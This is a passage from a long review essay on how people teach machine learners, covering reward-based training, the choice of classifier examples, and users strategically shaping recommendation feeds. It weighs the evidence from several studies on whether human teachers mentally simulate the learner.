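There is some evidence that teachers adjust when they are given a rule. Some algorithms treat a trainer's silence as information, and Cederborg and colleagues (2015) told trainers that the learner would take their silence as approval, or as disapproval. Zhang and colleagues report that these instructions changed what the trainers' silence meant. This resembles the first sign of planning from the opening section, where labels change when the teacher hears of a different update rule. But it is a weak example,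 because a trainer who learns that silence means "good" can just stay silent when she approves. She doesn't have to consider what the learner will do several steps later, which is where the dog trainers went wrong.

Habit seems to explain the dog experiments somewhat better, mainly because people kept going when their teaching failed. The habit probably started for good reasons, since commenting works on people. Two changes to the experiment would help settle this. First, researchers could ask the teacher, just before she gives a reward, what the dog will do next time. If she predicts that it will turn back for more and rewards it anyway, she isn't planning to get it into the house. If she predicts that it will go in, she has the wrong model. Second, they could tell half of the teachers that the dog will walk back to earn a treat twice. A teacher who plans should then save her treats for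 the house.

### Expecting machines to learn like people

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, concludes that good teaching depends on knowing how the pupil learns, so people who expect machines to learn as people do are likely to teach them badly. He suggests that this may be why the teachers in the dog experiments misled their learners.

His own evidence comes from neural networks, with no human teachers. He compared ordinary networks, which learn slowly from many examples, with networks that had already trained on many similar tasks and could pick up a new one quickly. In one test, a network had to learn the correct action in each of five situations. The ordinary network needed about 400 times as many steps to learn the fifth situation as the first, compared with about four times as many for the network with earlier training.

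A teacher who expects steady progress would badly misjudge the ordinary network. After it masters one situation, it fails at the next for a long time. She might conclude that her feedback was wrong and change it, when she only needed to wait. This mistake is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether people make it.

Learning speed is also a poor explanation for the loops. The reward-maximisers that planned ahead usually learned faster than those that used trial and error, yet people had more trouble teaching the planners because they needed few examples to work out where the rewards were. The teachers misjudged what the learner would use a reward for, and they could make that mistake even with a learner as quick as any person.

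The broader argument has better support. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trained real software agents with rewards, and the agents often unlearned what they had been taught or picked up unintended behaviour that the trainers failed to notice. People also have misconceptions about how image classifiers learn from examples, so teaching by example is at risk as well as teaching by evaluative feedback.

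One response is to build learners that use feedback the way people give it. MacGlashan and colleagues developed COACH, an algorithm that uses a person's feedback in place of the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. They used it to teach a TurtleBot robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to learning from raw images in Minecraft. An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats a person's feedback as depending only on how good the action is, regardless of what the learner usually does.

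Such a learner also has a model of its teacher, and that model can be wrong. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn poorly from three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback that inspired the algorithm. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

People also differ in how they teach. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Loftin and colleagues (2016) in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions, some mainly punished mistakes and some hardly responded. Their approach depended partly on their experience of training pets. A trainer's silence probably means the learner made a mistake if the trainer mainly rewards, and that it did well if the trainer mainly punishes.

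## Choosing examples for a classifier

Someone who trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, often picks the items as well as labelling them, whereas the dog trainers only chose how to respond to each step. Picking the items lets her plan without giving false labels. In the formula from the first section, she tries to choose the item x that will leave the learner in the best state, and y is that item's true label.

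For some classifiers, researchers can calculate the smallest set of examples that would teach the classifier and compare it with the examples people choose. Suppose a robot has to learn which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Every object has a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Objects above 50 are graspable, objects below 50 are not, and no object scores exactly 50. The robot keeps every boundary that fits the examples so far and discards the rest. If the teacher labels an object at 49 "not graspable" and one at 51 "graspable", only boundaries between 49 and 51 remain. These all classify every object the same way, so two examples are enough.

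Computer scientists call the set of rules that still fit the examples the version space. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that leaves only the right rule, and here it is 2. Showing objects at 0 and 100 instead would eliminate almost no rules. A robot that then picked a boundary at random would be off by 25 points on average, and would misclassify about a quarter of the objects if their scores were evenly spread.

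The best examples depend on the update rule. Another robot might put its boundary halfway between the closest examples of each kind. If the true boundary is at 30, objects at 10 and 50 teach this robot perfectly. Objects at 0 and 100 lead it to put the boundary at 50 and misclassify a fifth of the objects. But objects at 29 and 31 work for both robots, so a teacher who is unsure about the update rule can still do well by showing the objects that are hardest to tell apart.

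### Teaching a robot what people can pick up

In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu gave a task like this to 31 people from a university campus. Each person placed photographs of everyday objects along a ruler by how graspable they were, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. They then left the room, supposedly so that a humanlike robot could look at the order of the cards. When they came back, they taught the robot by holding up one card at a time and saying whether the object was graspable, using as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants did not know this.

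Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with another object away from the boundary. Participants used about eight cards on average.

Fourteen people mostly started with an object from each end of the scale and worked inwards. Another fourteen moved along the row in one direction. The other three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 people who could use their own words, and they told the robot why a person could grasp each object. They may have felt that this already stated the rule. None of the 15 people who could say only "graspable" or "not graspable" showed only graspable objects. Khan and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but an exact test on such small numbers gives a p of about 0.23.

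When the researchers asked participants why they had not started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. This could be a plan based on how people learn. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, describe research in which teachers deliberately choose helpful examples, which are most effective when the learner knows a teacher chose them. Starting with clear examples could also be a habit from teaching people.

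### Why clear examples can be the right ones

Khan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for starting with the extremes. A real object has many features besides graspability, such as its colour and age, and the robot isn't told which one matters. They assume the robot considers one feature at a time, picks a rule at random from all those that fit the examples, and keeps it until an example contradicts it.

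Suppose each object has nine irrelevant features, also scored from 0 to 100. Two randomly chosen objects differ by about 33 points on each of these, so rules based on irrelevant features have a total range of about 300 points. If the teacher shows objects with graspability scores of 49 and 51, rules based on graspability have a range of only 2 points. The robot's chance of picking the right feature is 2 in 302, and it misclassifies about half of all new objects. If she shows objects with scores of 0 and 100, that chance rises to 100 in 400, and the robot's error rate falls to about 44%.

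In general, let a be the score of the graspable example and b the score of the other one, both as fractions of the scale. Let c be the total range left on the irrelevant features. The expected error rate is

[(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)],

which is lowest when

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2 and b = 1 − a.

When c is 0, both examples should be at the boundary. When c is 3, as it is here, they should be at about 6 and 94. Further examples contradict most of the rules based on irrelevant features, so c shrinks and the best examples move towards the boundary. The table applies the formulas to the case with nine irrelevant features, using the average value of c after each pair.

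| Pair of examples | Range left on irrelevant features | Best scores to show |
|---|---|---|
| First | 300 points | 6 and 94 |
| Second | 60 points | 18 and 82 |
| Third | 13 points | 30 and 70 |
| Fourth | 3 points | 39 and 61 |
| Fifth | 0.6 points | 45 and 55 |

The examples people chose approached the boundary at a roughly similar pace. This supports the theory less than it may seem, because the gap between the closest examples of each kind cannot widen as the teacher shows more cards, and even someone choosing at random would tend to narrow it.

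The benefit of extreme examples also depends heavily on the robot picking rules at random. These examples leave more rules about graspability for the robot to pick from, but they don't rule out more of the irrelevant features than other examples do. A teacher who considered the irrelevant features could do better by showing a toy car and a real car of the same colour and shape, since no rule about colour or shape could explain why only one is graspable. Khan and colleagues assume the teacher ignores these features, which keeps her task simple.

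So the extremes are a good start for at least one kind of learner, but it isn't clear that the participants had such a learner in mind. Khan and colleagues suggest that the participants believed, "perhaps subconsciously", that the robot used many features. Their theory doesn't explain why nearly half of the participants worked along the row in one direction, which may have been the easiest way to pick up the cards. It does predict that people will start at the boundary when the objects have only one feature. The researchers planned to test this next, which would help show whether people plan, because those who start with clear examples out of habit should do so with these objects too.

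### Recipes for teaching

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), people taught a virtual robot that really learned, and they could test it at any time. The first experiment used cartoon faces with up to 16 features, each with two settings. An angry face, for example, had brows raised at the outer ends and a mouth turned down, and the other 14 features didn't matter. The robot kept every rule that fitted its examples and answered "Not sure" about a face unless all those rules agreed.

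The shortest lesson for the angry face has four steps.

1. Show an angry face. Any combination of its 16 features might be what makes it angry, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, rules are possible.
2. Change all 14 irrelevant features at once, and show the result as another angry face. Only the brows and mouth still match, so four rules remain: the brows matter, the mouth matters, both matter, or neither does.
3. Change only the brows, and show the result as a face that isn't angry. The brows must matter, so two rules remain.
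4. Put the brows back, change only the mouth, and show another face that isn't angry. The only rule left is that both matter.

Many people changed the features one at a time instead. Each new angry face with one irrelevant feature changed halves the number of possible rules, so it takes 14 examples to match step 2, and the whole lesson takes 17 instead of 4. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that this caution makes sense with a human pupil, who might lose track if many things changed at once. The robot could compare all the features at once, so it didn't need this caution.

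The researchers recruited 160 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half received a recipe like the one above. The others received only a description of the face and the promise of extra pay for whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. Each person taught one of four types of face.

| | No recipe (80 people) | Recipe (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the shortest possible lesson | 1 | 17 |
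| Left the robot with only the right rule | 17 | 41 |
| Robot's average accuracy after as many examples as the shortest lesson needs | 39% | 82% |

The accuracy figures count "Not sure" as a wrong answer. The difference between 39% and 82% is very large for such brief instructions, but it doesn't show that the instructions helped people plan, because people could follow them without knowing why they worked. Cakmak and Thomaz chose not to explain how the robot learned because they thought it would take too long, and because most people would still find it difficult to work out the best lesson.

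People's mistakes also suggest that few of those with the recipe kept track of what the robot could conclude. Of the 80 people in that group, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 carried out the recipe perfectly. If someone changes both the brows and the mouth in step 3, the robot learns that at least one of them matters but not which one. A teacher simulating the robot might notice this. But some people found it hard to remember which features they had already switched, so poor memory could explain many of the mistakes.

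One in four people without a recipe had some idea of which examples would be informative. The only one who taught optimally said that he first changed everything except the key features, then changed only the key features. Another person described the same strategy but carried it out incorrectly, and 18 more described at least two of its steps. It is hard to say whether these people simulated this robot or thought about how to make the point clear to anyone, because both approaches would produce the same examples.

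Cakmak and Thomaz also gave 40 more people looser advice, which was to make the angry faces as different from each other as possible and the other faces almost angry. This worked better than no guidance but not as well as the recipe. People complained that they didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop.

### Guessing what a classifier will confuse

A teacher who wants to show an example that is almost angry, or almost a polar bear, has to predict what would be hard for the classifier. In another of their experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz had 40 people teach a robot to recognise polar bears using 50 photographs, half of them of other animals. The robot gave each photograph the same label as the most similar example it had seen, judging similarity only by the colours and where they appeared in the picture. Cakmak and Thomaz told everyone that the robot analysed colour, and also advised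 half of them to choose pictures that were easy to confuse.

The people with this advice chose more animals standing in snow and more seals against blue water, which was also in the background of several polar bear photographs. These were good predictions for a robot that looks at colour. But they also chose one photograph of a panda more often. A panda looks like a polar bear to a person, but this photograph was not especially close in colour to the polar bear photographs. People seem to have used both what they had heard about the robot and their own sense of which animals are alike.

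People given the advice had more accurate robots after five examples (p = 0.046), but both groups' robots were nearly perfect by the end. Neither group was likely to find the best lesson, a pair of photographs, one from each category, that was enough for the robot to classify all 50 correctly. These were not the photographs that looked easiest to confuse. A computer found them by testing each example on the learner and keeping the one that improved it most. A person would have 25 × 25 = 625 pairs to consider, and Cakmak and Thomaz regard this kind of search as intractable for human teachers. The advice to choose confusing examples therefore substitutes for forward simulation, and someone who follows it well may still be unable to predict how the robot will classify the next picture.

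In a further experiment, 40 people trained a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha drawn with a mouse. Those advised to draw near-misses trained more accurate programs. Of the 20 people given no advice, 4 still described the whole strategy and 2 described part of it. One said he gave a few alphas, then some obvious non-alphas, and then tested shapes close to alpha to fill the gap.

People were worse at judging when a learner had finished learning. The researchers asked the people teaching faces to stop when they thought the robot had learned the category, but 63 of the 80 without a recipe stopped while more than one rule was still possible, so the robot would still have answered "Not sure" to some faces. Some people may have just wanted to finish, since the experiments paid only 40 or 50 cents. But they could have found these gaps by testing the robot, and many evidently didn't test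 the right faces.

Sixteen people without a recipe mentioned testing as part of their strategy. A common version was to test the robot on a face and give that face as an example only if the answer was "Not sure". This is sensible but slow, and it requires very little simulation because the teacher can see where the robot is uncertain instead of having to predict it. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that testing can also help her build a better mental model of what the robot knows and how it learns.

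### Novices and a sketch recogniser

Neural networks are much harder to predict than the face-learning robot, which followed a simple rule that a patient person could work through on paper. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) observed 12 novices teaching a neural network to recognise sketches. The novices trained it bit by bit in a web tool called Marcelle-Sketch and said what they were thinking as they worked.

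The teachers' strategies varied widely, and this affected how well the network performed. The order of the sketches was especially important early on. One likely reason is that the fourth sketch makes up a quarter of the network's examples so far, while the fortieth makes up only a small fraction. Simulating the network would therefore help a teacher most at the start, but this is also when she has had the least chance to learn how it behaves.

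Simple operations on the drawings helped people understand the network, while some inherent properties of neural networks confused them. Suppose the network recognises a teacher's drawing of a cat but stops recognising it when she removes the whiskers. She then has good evidence that the whiskers matter. This tells her about the network's present state, θ, but not about the update rule, U.

Someone training an image classifier may foresee its mistakes without knowing how to correct them. If the network fails to recognize a cat without whiskers, labelling that picture as a cat might fix the mistake, or it might make the network start to confuse cats with rabbits. To learn about the update rule, the person would have to compare the network's answers before and after adding an example. A tool that updates as people teach it lets them make this comparison.

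Asking people to think aloud gives more direct evidence of their beliefs than their drawings do, but it may make them reason more than they otherwise would. The study had 12 participants, so it is better evidence of which strategies and misunderstandings occur than of how common they are.

### Ninety photographs from a phone

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, asked a larger group, 100 Mechanical Turk workers, to train an object recogniser with their phones. Just over half had never heard of machine learning or didn't know what it did. Each worker chose three similar objects, such as three spice jars or three cereal boxes, and took 30 photographs of each. The researchers used these photographs to retrain the last layer of a neural network already trained on a large collection of images. The worker then tested it with five new photographs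 of each object and saw the name it gave each time, but not how confident it was. Each worker then had a second chance to train the recogniser from scratch and test it again.

The instructions were to train a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", with $2 promised for passing a robustness test and $3 for doing better the second time. The test actually checked only the quality of the photographs. Someone planning for the stated goal should have imagined other rooms, lighting and ways of holding the phone, and included as many as possible.

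| What the worker varied for at least one object | Training photographs, first attempt | Test photographs, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the picture | 65 workers | 57 workers |
| Viewpoint | 63 workers | 49 workers |
| Location | 39 workers | 21 workers |
| Lighting | 19 workers | 6 workers |
| None of these | 23 workers | 30 workers |

Most workers seem to have understood that variety helps. After training, 52 of them said that different angles, backgrounds, distances or lighting mattered. But only 11 varied all four, and not everyone acted on what they knew. One worker took the first set of photographs without any variation, then said that different angles would help the recogniser, and varied the size and viewpoint on the second attempt.

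Teachers can also easily add variety in a way that misleads the learner. Forty-seven workers varied something for one or two of their objects but not for all three. If someone photographs the cinnamon in several rooms but the paprika only on a white counter, the network can use the counter as a sign of paprika and may misidentify cinnamon that is later placed there. To avoid this, a teacher has to think about the whole set of photographs, because each one is fine on its own.

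One worker suspected that the recogniser had confused the curry with the cumin because a black stove behind the curry looked like the cumin's black cap, and proposed changing the background. This is probably the study's clearest example of a mental model of the learner, because the worker identified a feature that the network might be using, linked it to the training photographs and worked out how to change them. The explanation may have been wrong, but the worker was doing more than supplying clear pictures.

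### Mistaken models that can still work

Some workers' beliefs about the recogniser were less accurate. Of the 23 who varied nothing, five said that photographs should be consistent, and one of them wanted the pictures to look similar. This is partly right, because a recogniser does better when its training photographs resemble the ones it will later classify, but it learns little more from 30 nearly identical photographs than from one.

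Many workers who mentioned labels seemed to think that the network would read them. One expected it to recognise the cereals by name. Of the 100 workers, 98 photographed the side with the logo or label. This was a good choice even though the belief was wrong, because the network can learn the colours and shapes on a label without reading any words. The mistake would matter only if two packets had the same design except for a few small letters. The worker would then expect the recogniser to tell them apart easily, but it might well fail.

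Four workers also photographed what was in their containers, such as cinnamon powder. A person who sees the powder poured from a jar understands that the two belong together, but the network can only learn that two very different-looking things have the same name. Hong and colleagues count expecting the recogniser to make this connection, and believing that it can read, as misconceptions about its ability to reason. Like the example of the panda among the polar bears, these misconceptions suggest that people fill the gaps in their model of the learner with what a human would notice or infer.

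### Trying a second time

Hong and colleagues found that most workers did not change their strategy when they trained the recogniser again. The recogniser's average score, where 1 would mean no mistakes, was 0.746 after the first attempt and 0.749 after the second. Twenty-two workers had said they would change nothing, and another 22 had said they would add more variety. Of those who had planned to add variety, 13 added a new kind of variation, 5 may have extended one they had already used, and 4 did neither.

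The workers who wanted to change nothing had reason to be satisfied, since their recognisers averaged 0.98 in the first test, much better than the others. But the workers took the test photographs themselves, and 30 of the 100 didn't vary them at all. A recogniser trained and tested on photographs from the same kitchen table can score perfectly and still fail elsewhere. Some of the other workers may also have struggled for reasons that more careful teaching couldn't fix, because 38 of the 78 who didn't say "nothing" had chosen spices, which often come in similar jars.

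Fewer workers varied the background the second time (p = 0.037), which was the only statistically detectable change. The researchers compared about 25 characteristics of the photographs, and chance alone would produce roughly one result of this size. If anything, the change made the recogniser less robust. Hong and colleagues suspect that workers were making their training photographs more like their test photographs to get a better score. If so, they were planning, but to do well on their own test rather than to meet the goal in the instructions. In terms of the formula, their U would be good enough, but their V would differ from the one the researchers had in mind.

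The lack of change is not strong evidence against planning either. The researchers mostly recorded whether a kind of variation was present, so someone who went from two backgrounds to ten would show no change in the data. The workers also had only one chance to revise. The recogniser displayed only the name of the object it identified, so a worker who got a wrong answer did not know whether the background, the lighting or the jar was responsible. Nineteen workers said they had no idea what to change.

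### Measuring forward simulation directly

The quality of the examples people choose is only weak evidence of whether they use forward simulation. They can choose good examples without it by following a recipe, copying what works with human pupils, or testing until the gaps are gone. People who choose bad examples may be simulating the wrong learner. Cakmak and Thomaz similarly note that the examples people gave may be optimal for some other learner.

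The way people are asked to teach can also hide what they believe. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (Ramos, Ng and colleagues, 2020), people used office materials instead of a fixed interface to teach someone playing the part of the learning system. They expressed knowledge that went beyond labels, and judged the learner by more than its predictions. Three people in the graspability study also gave the robot reasons when they could. Someone who holds up a card and explains the rule may have a clear idea of what she wants the learner to understand, but an interface that accepts only labels would record very little of it. She may still be wrong to expect that a classifier can use her explanation.

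More recent work on novices also studies how people test classifiers, not only how they train them. Sanchez's *Publications* lists a 2026 paper on people's strategies for testing image classifiers and a 2026 review of methods for studying mental models of AI. Mohammadzadeh (2025) wrote a doctoral thesis, *Construction of Model Behavior by Novices through Interaction with Machine Learning*. Hilke, Pope and colleagues describe *Breakable Machine*, a classroom game in which pupils aged 10 to 15 try to fool an image classifier by changing their appearance or surroundings. To succeed by more than luck, pupils have to predict the classifier's mistakes, which requires a mental model of how it behaves now but not of how another training example would change it.

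Researchers could also ask people teaching a classifier what the learner will do next, as suggested for the dog trainers. Before adding a photograph, a teacher could predict how the classifier will label five others after training on it. One example usually changes few labels, so she could do well by predicting that nothing will change. The photographs whose labels do change are therefore the informative ones. If she predicts these changes better than someone who has seen only the classifier's present answers, she has some knowledge of the update rule. Researchers could then check whether she chooses the photographs she expects to help most.

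## Liking and skipping to shape a recommendation feed

Most people who train an algorithm do so while listening to music or watching videos. Recommendation services use their likes, skips and viewing times as labels. The people who steered the optimiser were invited to give false answers, but nobody invites a listener to ignore a song she enjoys so that the service won't recommend similar ones all week.

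Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt to the algorithm in this way. They use "strategization" to mean choosing how to respond to an item partly for its effect on later recommendations. This is broader than giving strategic labels, because it includes pressing "like" more often on songs one really likes.

In their model, a naive user responds to each item in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A strategic user maximises her total enjoyment over all the items she will see, using her beliefs about the algorithm to predict how her early responses will affect what she is shown later. The planning teacher in the word searches maximised her total reward in much the same way.

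Suppose a user sees an unusually good cat video that is worth 3 to her. Cat videos are normally worth 1, and the videos in her usual mix are worth 2 each. She believes that watching to the end will fill the rest of her feed with cats. If she plans to see ten more videos, watching gives her 3 + 10 × 1 = 13 and skipping gives her 10 × 2 = 20, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. If she plans to see only two more, watching gives her 5 and skipping gives her 4, so she watches. If she plans to see ten more but believes that the service learns only from likes, she can watch the video without liking it and get 3 + 10 × 2 = 23. A naive user watches in all three cases.

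A strategic user should therefore change her behaviour when her beliefs about the algorithm change or when she has more or less to gain from future recommendations. Cen and colleagues varied both.

### A music player with random songs

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another part of it. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196 popular ones, regardless of what the person pressed.

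At the start, the researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was meant to find out what people in general like, and didn't mention recommendations. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would a service such as Spotify.

Before the second session, the researchers randomly divided people again. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told a third group nothing new. The table compares the first two groups with the third. It also compares people who expected recommendations with people who didn't.

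| Behaviour in the second session | Heard that likes count more | Heard that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No detectable change | No detectable change | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks, such as pausing | No detectable change | No detectable change | 6.9 more |
| Average time per song | No detectable change | No detectable change | Shorter |
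| Variation in time per song | Perhaps smaller (p = 0.06) | Perhaps larger (p = 0.06) | Smaller |

People who had heard that likes count more used the two buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who had heard about listening time. The share of people who pressed the buttons at most once was 4% among those who had heard about likes, 15% among those who heard nothing new, and 23% among those who had heard about listening time.

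### Changing only the description

The experiment kept the songs and buttons the same and changed only the description of the algorithm. On a real service, a new algorithm also brings new songs, so a listener who starts pressing "like" more often may just be hearing better music. Someone who never thinks about the algorithm while listening has no reason to react to a new description, so the experiment is a strong test of whether people act on a mental model. It tests for the first sign of planning, a response to a different update rule.

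The drop in likes among people who had heard about listening time is the most informative result, because their instructions didn't mention likes. They seem to have concluded that the buttons now mattered less. If so, they must have previously assumed that likes mattered, probably because they think likes matter on the services they normally use.

The test doesn't require much forward simulation, though, because a person who hears that likes count can just press "like" more often. The researchers also didn't know what people thought of each song, so the extra likes may all have been for songs people actually liked.

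In a harder version, researchers could tell half of the participants that a like brings more songs by the same artist, and the other half that it brings more songs that sound similar. Someone who loves a band but hates one of its songs would have a reason to like the song only if she was in the first group. At least one participant reasoned this way without prompting. They said "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm" after giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar songs.

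### People with nothing to gain

In the model, beliefs about the algorithm should matter only to people who expect recommendations. People who didn't expect any had no future songs to influence, so they should have behaved like naive users. But the description of the algorithm changed their likes about as much as it did for people who expected recommendations, which Cen and colleagues describe as surprising.

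The experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between people who expected recommendations and those who didn't. As I read the regression's margins of error, they are consistent with hearing about likes raising button use by about 60% in the first group and only 20% in the second.

If the effect really was similar in both groups, selfish planning can't explain all of it. People who weren't expecting recommendations may have wanted to give the researchers an accurate picture of public taste, just as people in the bargaining experiments trained an AI for strangers as firmly as for themselves. Or they may have been following habits from Spotify. Cen and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that such habits would make the effect of expecting recommendations look smaller than it is.

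The extra 3.6 ratings from people who expected recommendations may come mostly from hearing more songs. These people moved through the songs faster, so they had more to rate in five minutes. When Cen and colleagues analysed likes and dislikes per song, they no longer detected the increase, whereas the effects of the description remained clear.

Cen and colleagues suggest that people hurried through songs, spending less time on ones they enjoyed, so that they could give the algorithm more feedback. That would be planning, but people may also have hurried because they had just been told they were testing a music discovery system, which put them in the mood to browse.

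### Whether people were trying to please the researchers

Telling people that the algorithm tracks their likes is close to asking them to use the like button. Cen and colleagues accept that this could have influenced some participants, but give three reasons why it can't explain the overall results.

One argument is that each person heard only one account of what the study was for, and that account didn't explain how the algorithm worked, so it would have been hard to guess that the researchers expected more clicking from people who were going to get recommendations. This is reasonable, but someone who believes she is testing a new algorithm may try out all the controls just to be helpful. The increase in pausing and jumping around also fits that explanation, since nobody had said that the algorithm learned from those clicks.

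Another is that people changed behaviour that their instructions hadn't mentioned. The drop in likes among those who had heard about listening time supports this well. Cen and colleagues also say that people who had heard about likes significantly changed how much their listening times varied, but the p-value was 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons, so this evidence is weaker.

They also found a difference by age. When they expected recommendations, participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips, while older participants made 1.3 more (p = 0.03). Cen and colleagues think a wish to please would not differ by age in this way. But younger and older people might well have different ideas of how to be helpful. This was also the clearest of several age comparisons, most of which found no detectable difference.

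### What people said they do elsewhere

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked people whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on the services they normally use. They counted an answer as a clear yes only if the person described anticipating how their behaviour would affect later recommendations and changing it for that reason. By this standard, about 47% strategize, 28% don't, and the rest gave unclear answers.

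The 47% is a rough figure. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up to hear similar ones, which may have suggested answers to people.

The answers are more useful as evidence of the kinds of reasoning people use. Some people hold back a like because they enjoy only one type of song by an artist. Some keep several accounts, or won't let a friend with different tastes search on their phone. One person clicks "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they do, to keep the algorithm from building a narrow profile of them.

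### Beliefs about feeds

In 2012 only 38% of people knew that an algorithm curated their feed, according to *Karrie Karahalios* (2017), Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by that researcher. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users and identified ten folk theories of how the site chose posts. One of them, the personal engagement theory, concerns how a person's own likes and clicks affect that choice. Someone who holds this theory has a reason to like a post to influence which posts they see later.

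In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) studied where people's theories about their feeds come from. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly about who would see their own posts. Nearly nine in ten drew on their experience of the platform, and half combined this with outside sources such as friends or magazines. One participant, whose brother kept seeing wrestling videos among posts about cats, guessed that the brother had once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it.

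People often treated a theory as good enough if it got them what they wanted. A student who had moved to the United States noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, and concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. The student started using them and got more attention from friends in India. This informally tested the theory, but the student's photographs or network could have improved at the same time, and DeVito and colleagues don't establish whether the theory was correct.

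DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of the theories to be flexible, meaning that people were willing to revise them, and 29% to be rigid. They based this partly on how people reacted when the interviewer suggested other factors that might matter. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations of the platform, which suggests that experience alone doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken theory.

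### Skipping videos on TikTok

For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about how they tried to get rid of unwanted videos. Nine scrolled past them quickly because they believed the algorithm measures how long people watch. Four tried to crowd them out by searching for or commenting on things they preferred. Only two used the "Not Interested" button, and two filtered out keywords. Many had little success, but the researchers had recruited people who were trying to avoid particular content, so the sample probably leaves out users who were satisfied with their feeds.

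Software can test the belief about viewing time much better than a user can. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created TikTok accounts controlled by a program and copied one account's viewing history to several others, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed over the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested".

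The nine people who scrolled quickly were right that skipping works, but they used the weaker method. In the full experiment, which also covered fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" beat skipping in 10 of 15 runs, and there was no detectable difference in the other five. Users may not know about the button, since they have to press and hold a video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

Users also have to keep skipping a topic to keep seeing less of it. After 200 videos, some accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again. In 11 of the 15 runs, they soon saw detectably more of it than accounts that kept skipping. A user who concludes that skipping does nothing may have skipped for a while and then watched a few of the videos.

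*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found no sign that a like immediately brings similar videos, which is another common belief. TikTok users donated their viewing histories, 66 of which included a list of likes. The researchers used a language model that can process video to compare each liked video with the 10, 50 or 100 videos just before and after it. In all three cases, the videos after the liked one were less similar to it than the videos before it.

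This is weaker evidence against the belief than it seems. People may be more likely to press "like" during a run of similar videos, as the researchers suggest. Any such run ends eventually, so the later videos would look less similar even if the like had made the run last longer. A better test would compare people who pressed "like" in the middle of such a run with people in the middle of similar runs who didn't. The study also covers only the next 100 videos, about a third of what these users watched in a day.

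An ordinary user would find it very hard to test either belief. She has one account, so she can't see what her feed would have contained if she had acted differently. The feed also changes a lot by itself. When the researchers sorted videos into 100 groups, about four of a user's five most-watched groups changed from one day to the next. If she gets tired of cooking videos on a day full of them and starts skipping them, she will probably see fewer the next day whatever she does. She may then credit the skipping, or almost anything else she had tried instead.

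### The theory of strategic classification

The theory by Hardt and colleagues, mentioned earlier with the bargaining experiments, founded strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to an algorithm that makes decisions about them. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) explain in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* that early work assumed people knew the algorithm perfectly and responded optimally.

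Suppose a bank lends to anyone who declares a score of at least 60. A loan is worth 10 points to an applicant, and each point she exaggerates her score by takes 1 away from that. Someone with a true score of 52 gains 2 by declaring 60, while someone with a true score of 45 would lose 5, so she doesn't exaggerate. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 therefore declares exactly 60.

A bank that expects this can raise its threshold to 70, so that only people who really score 60 or more find reaching it worthwhile. This works only if applicants behave as the theory assumes. An honest applicant with a score of 62 who doesn't know the threshold, or hasn't thought of exaggerating, is now denied a loan.

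Recommendation feeds differ slightly from loan applications. A loan applicant wants approval whether or not she deserves it, while a listener usually wants the service to understand her taste and interacts with it repeatedly. But the assumption about what people know and how well they calculate is much the same in both cases.

The evidence supports part of that assumption. Cen and colleagues show that people respond to their beliefs about an algorithm, mostly in a sensible direction. They don't show that people respond optimally, and they leave open whether strategizing gets people better recommendations. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess how the algorithm works, and their folk theories differ.

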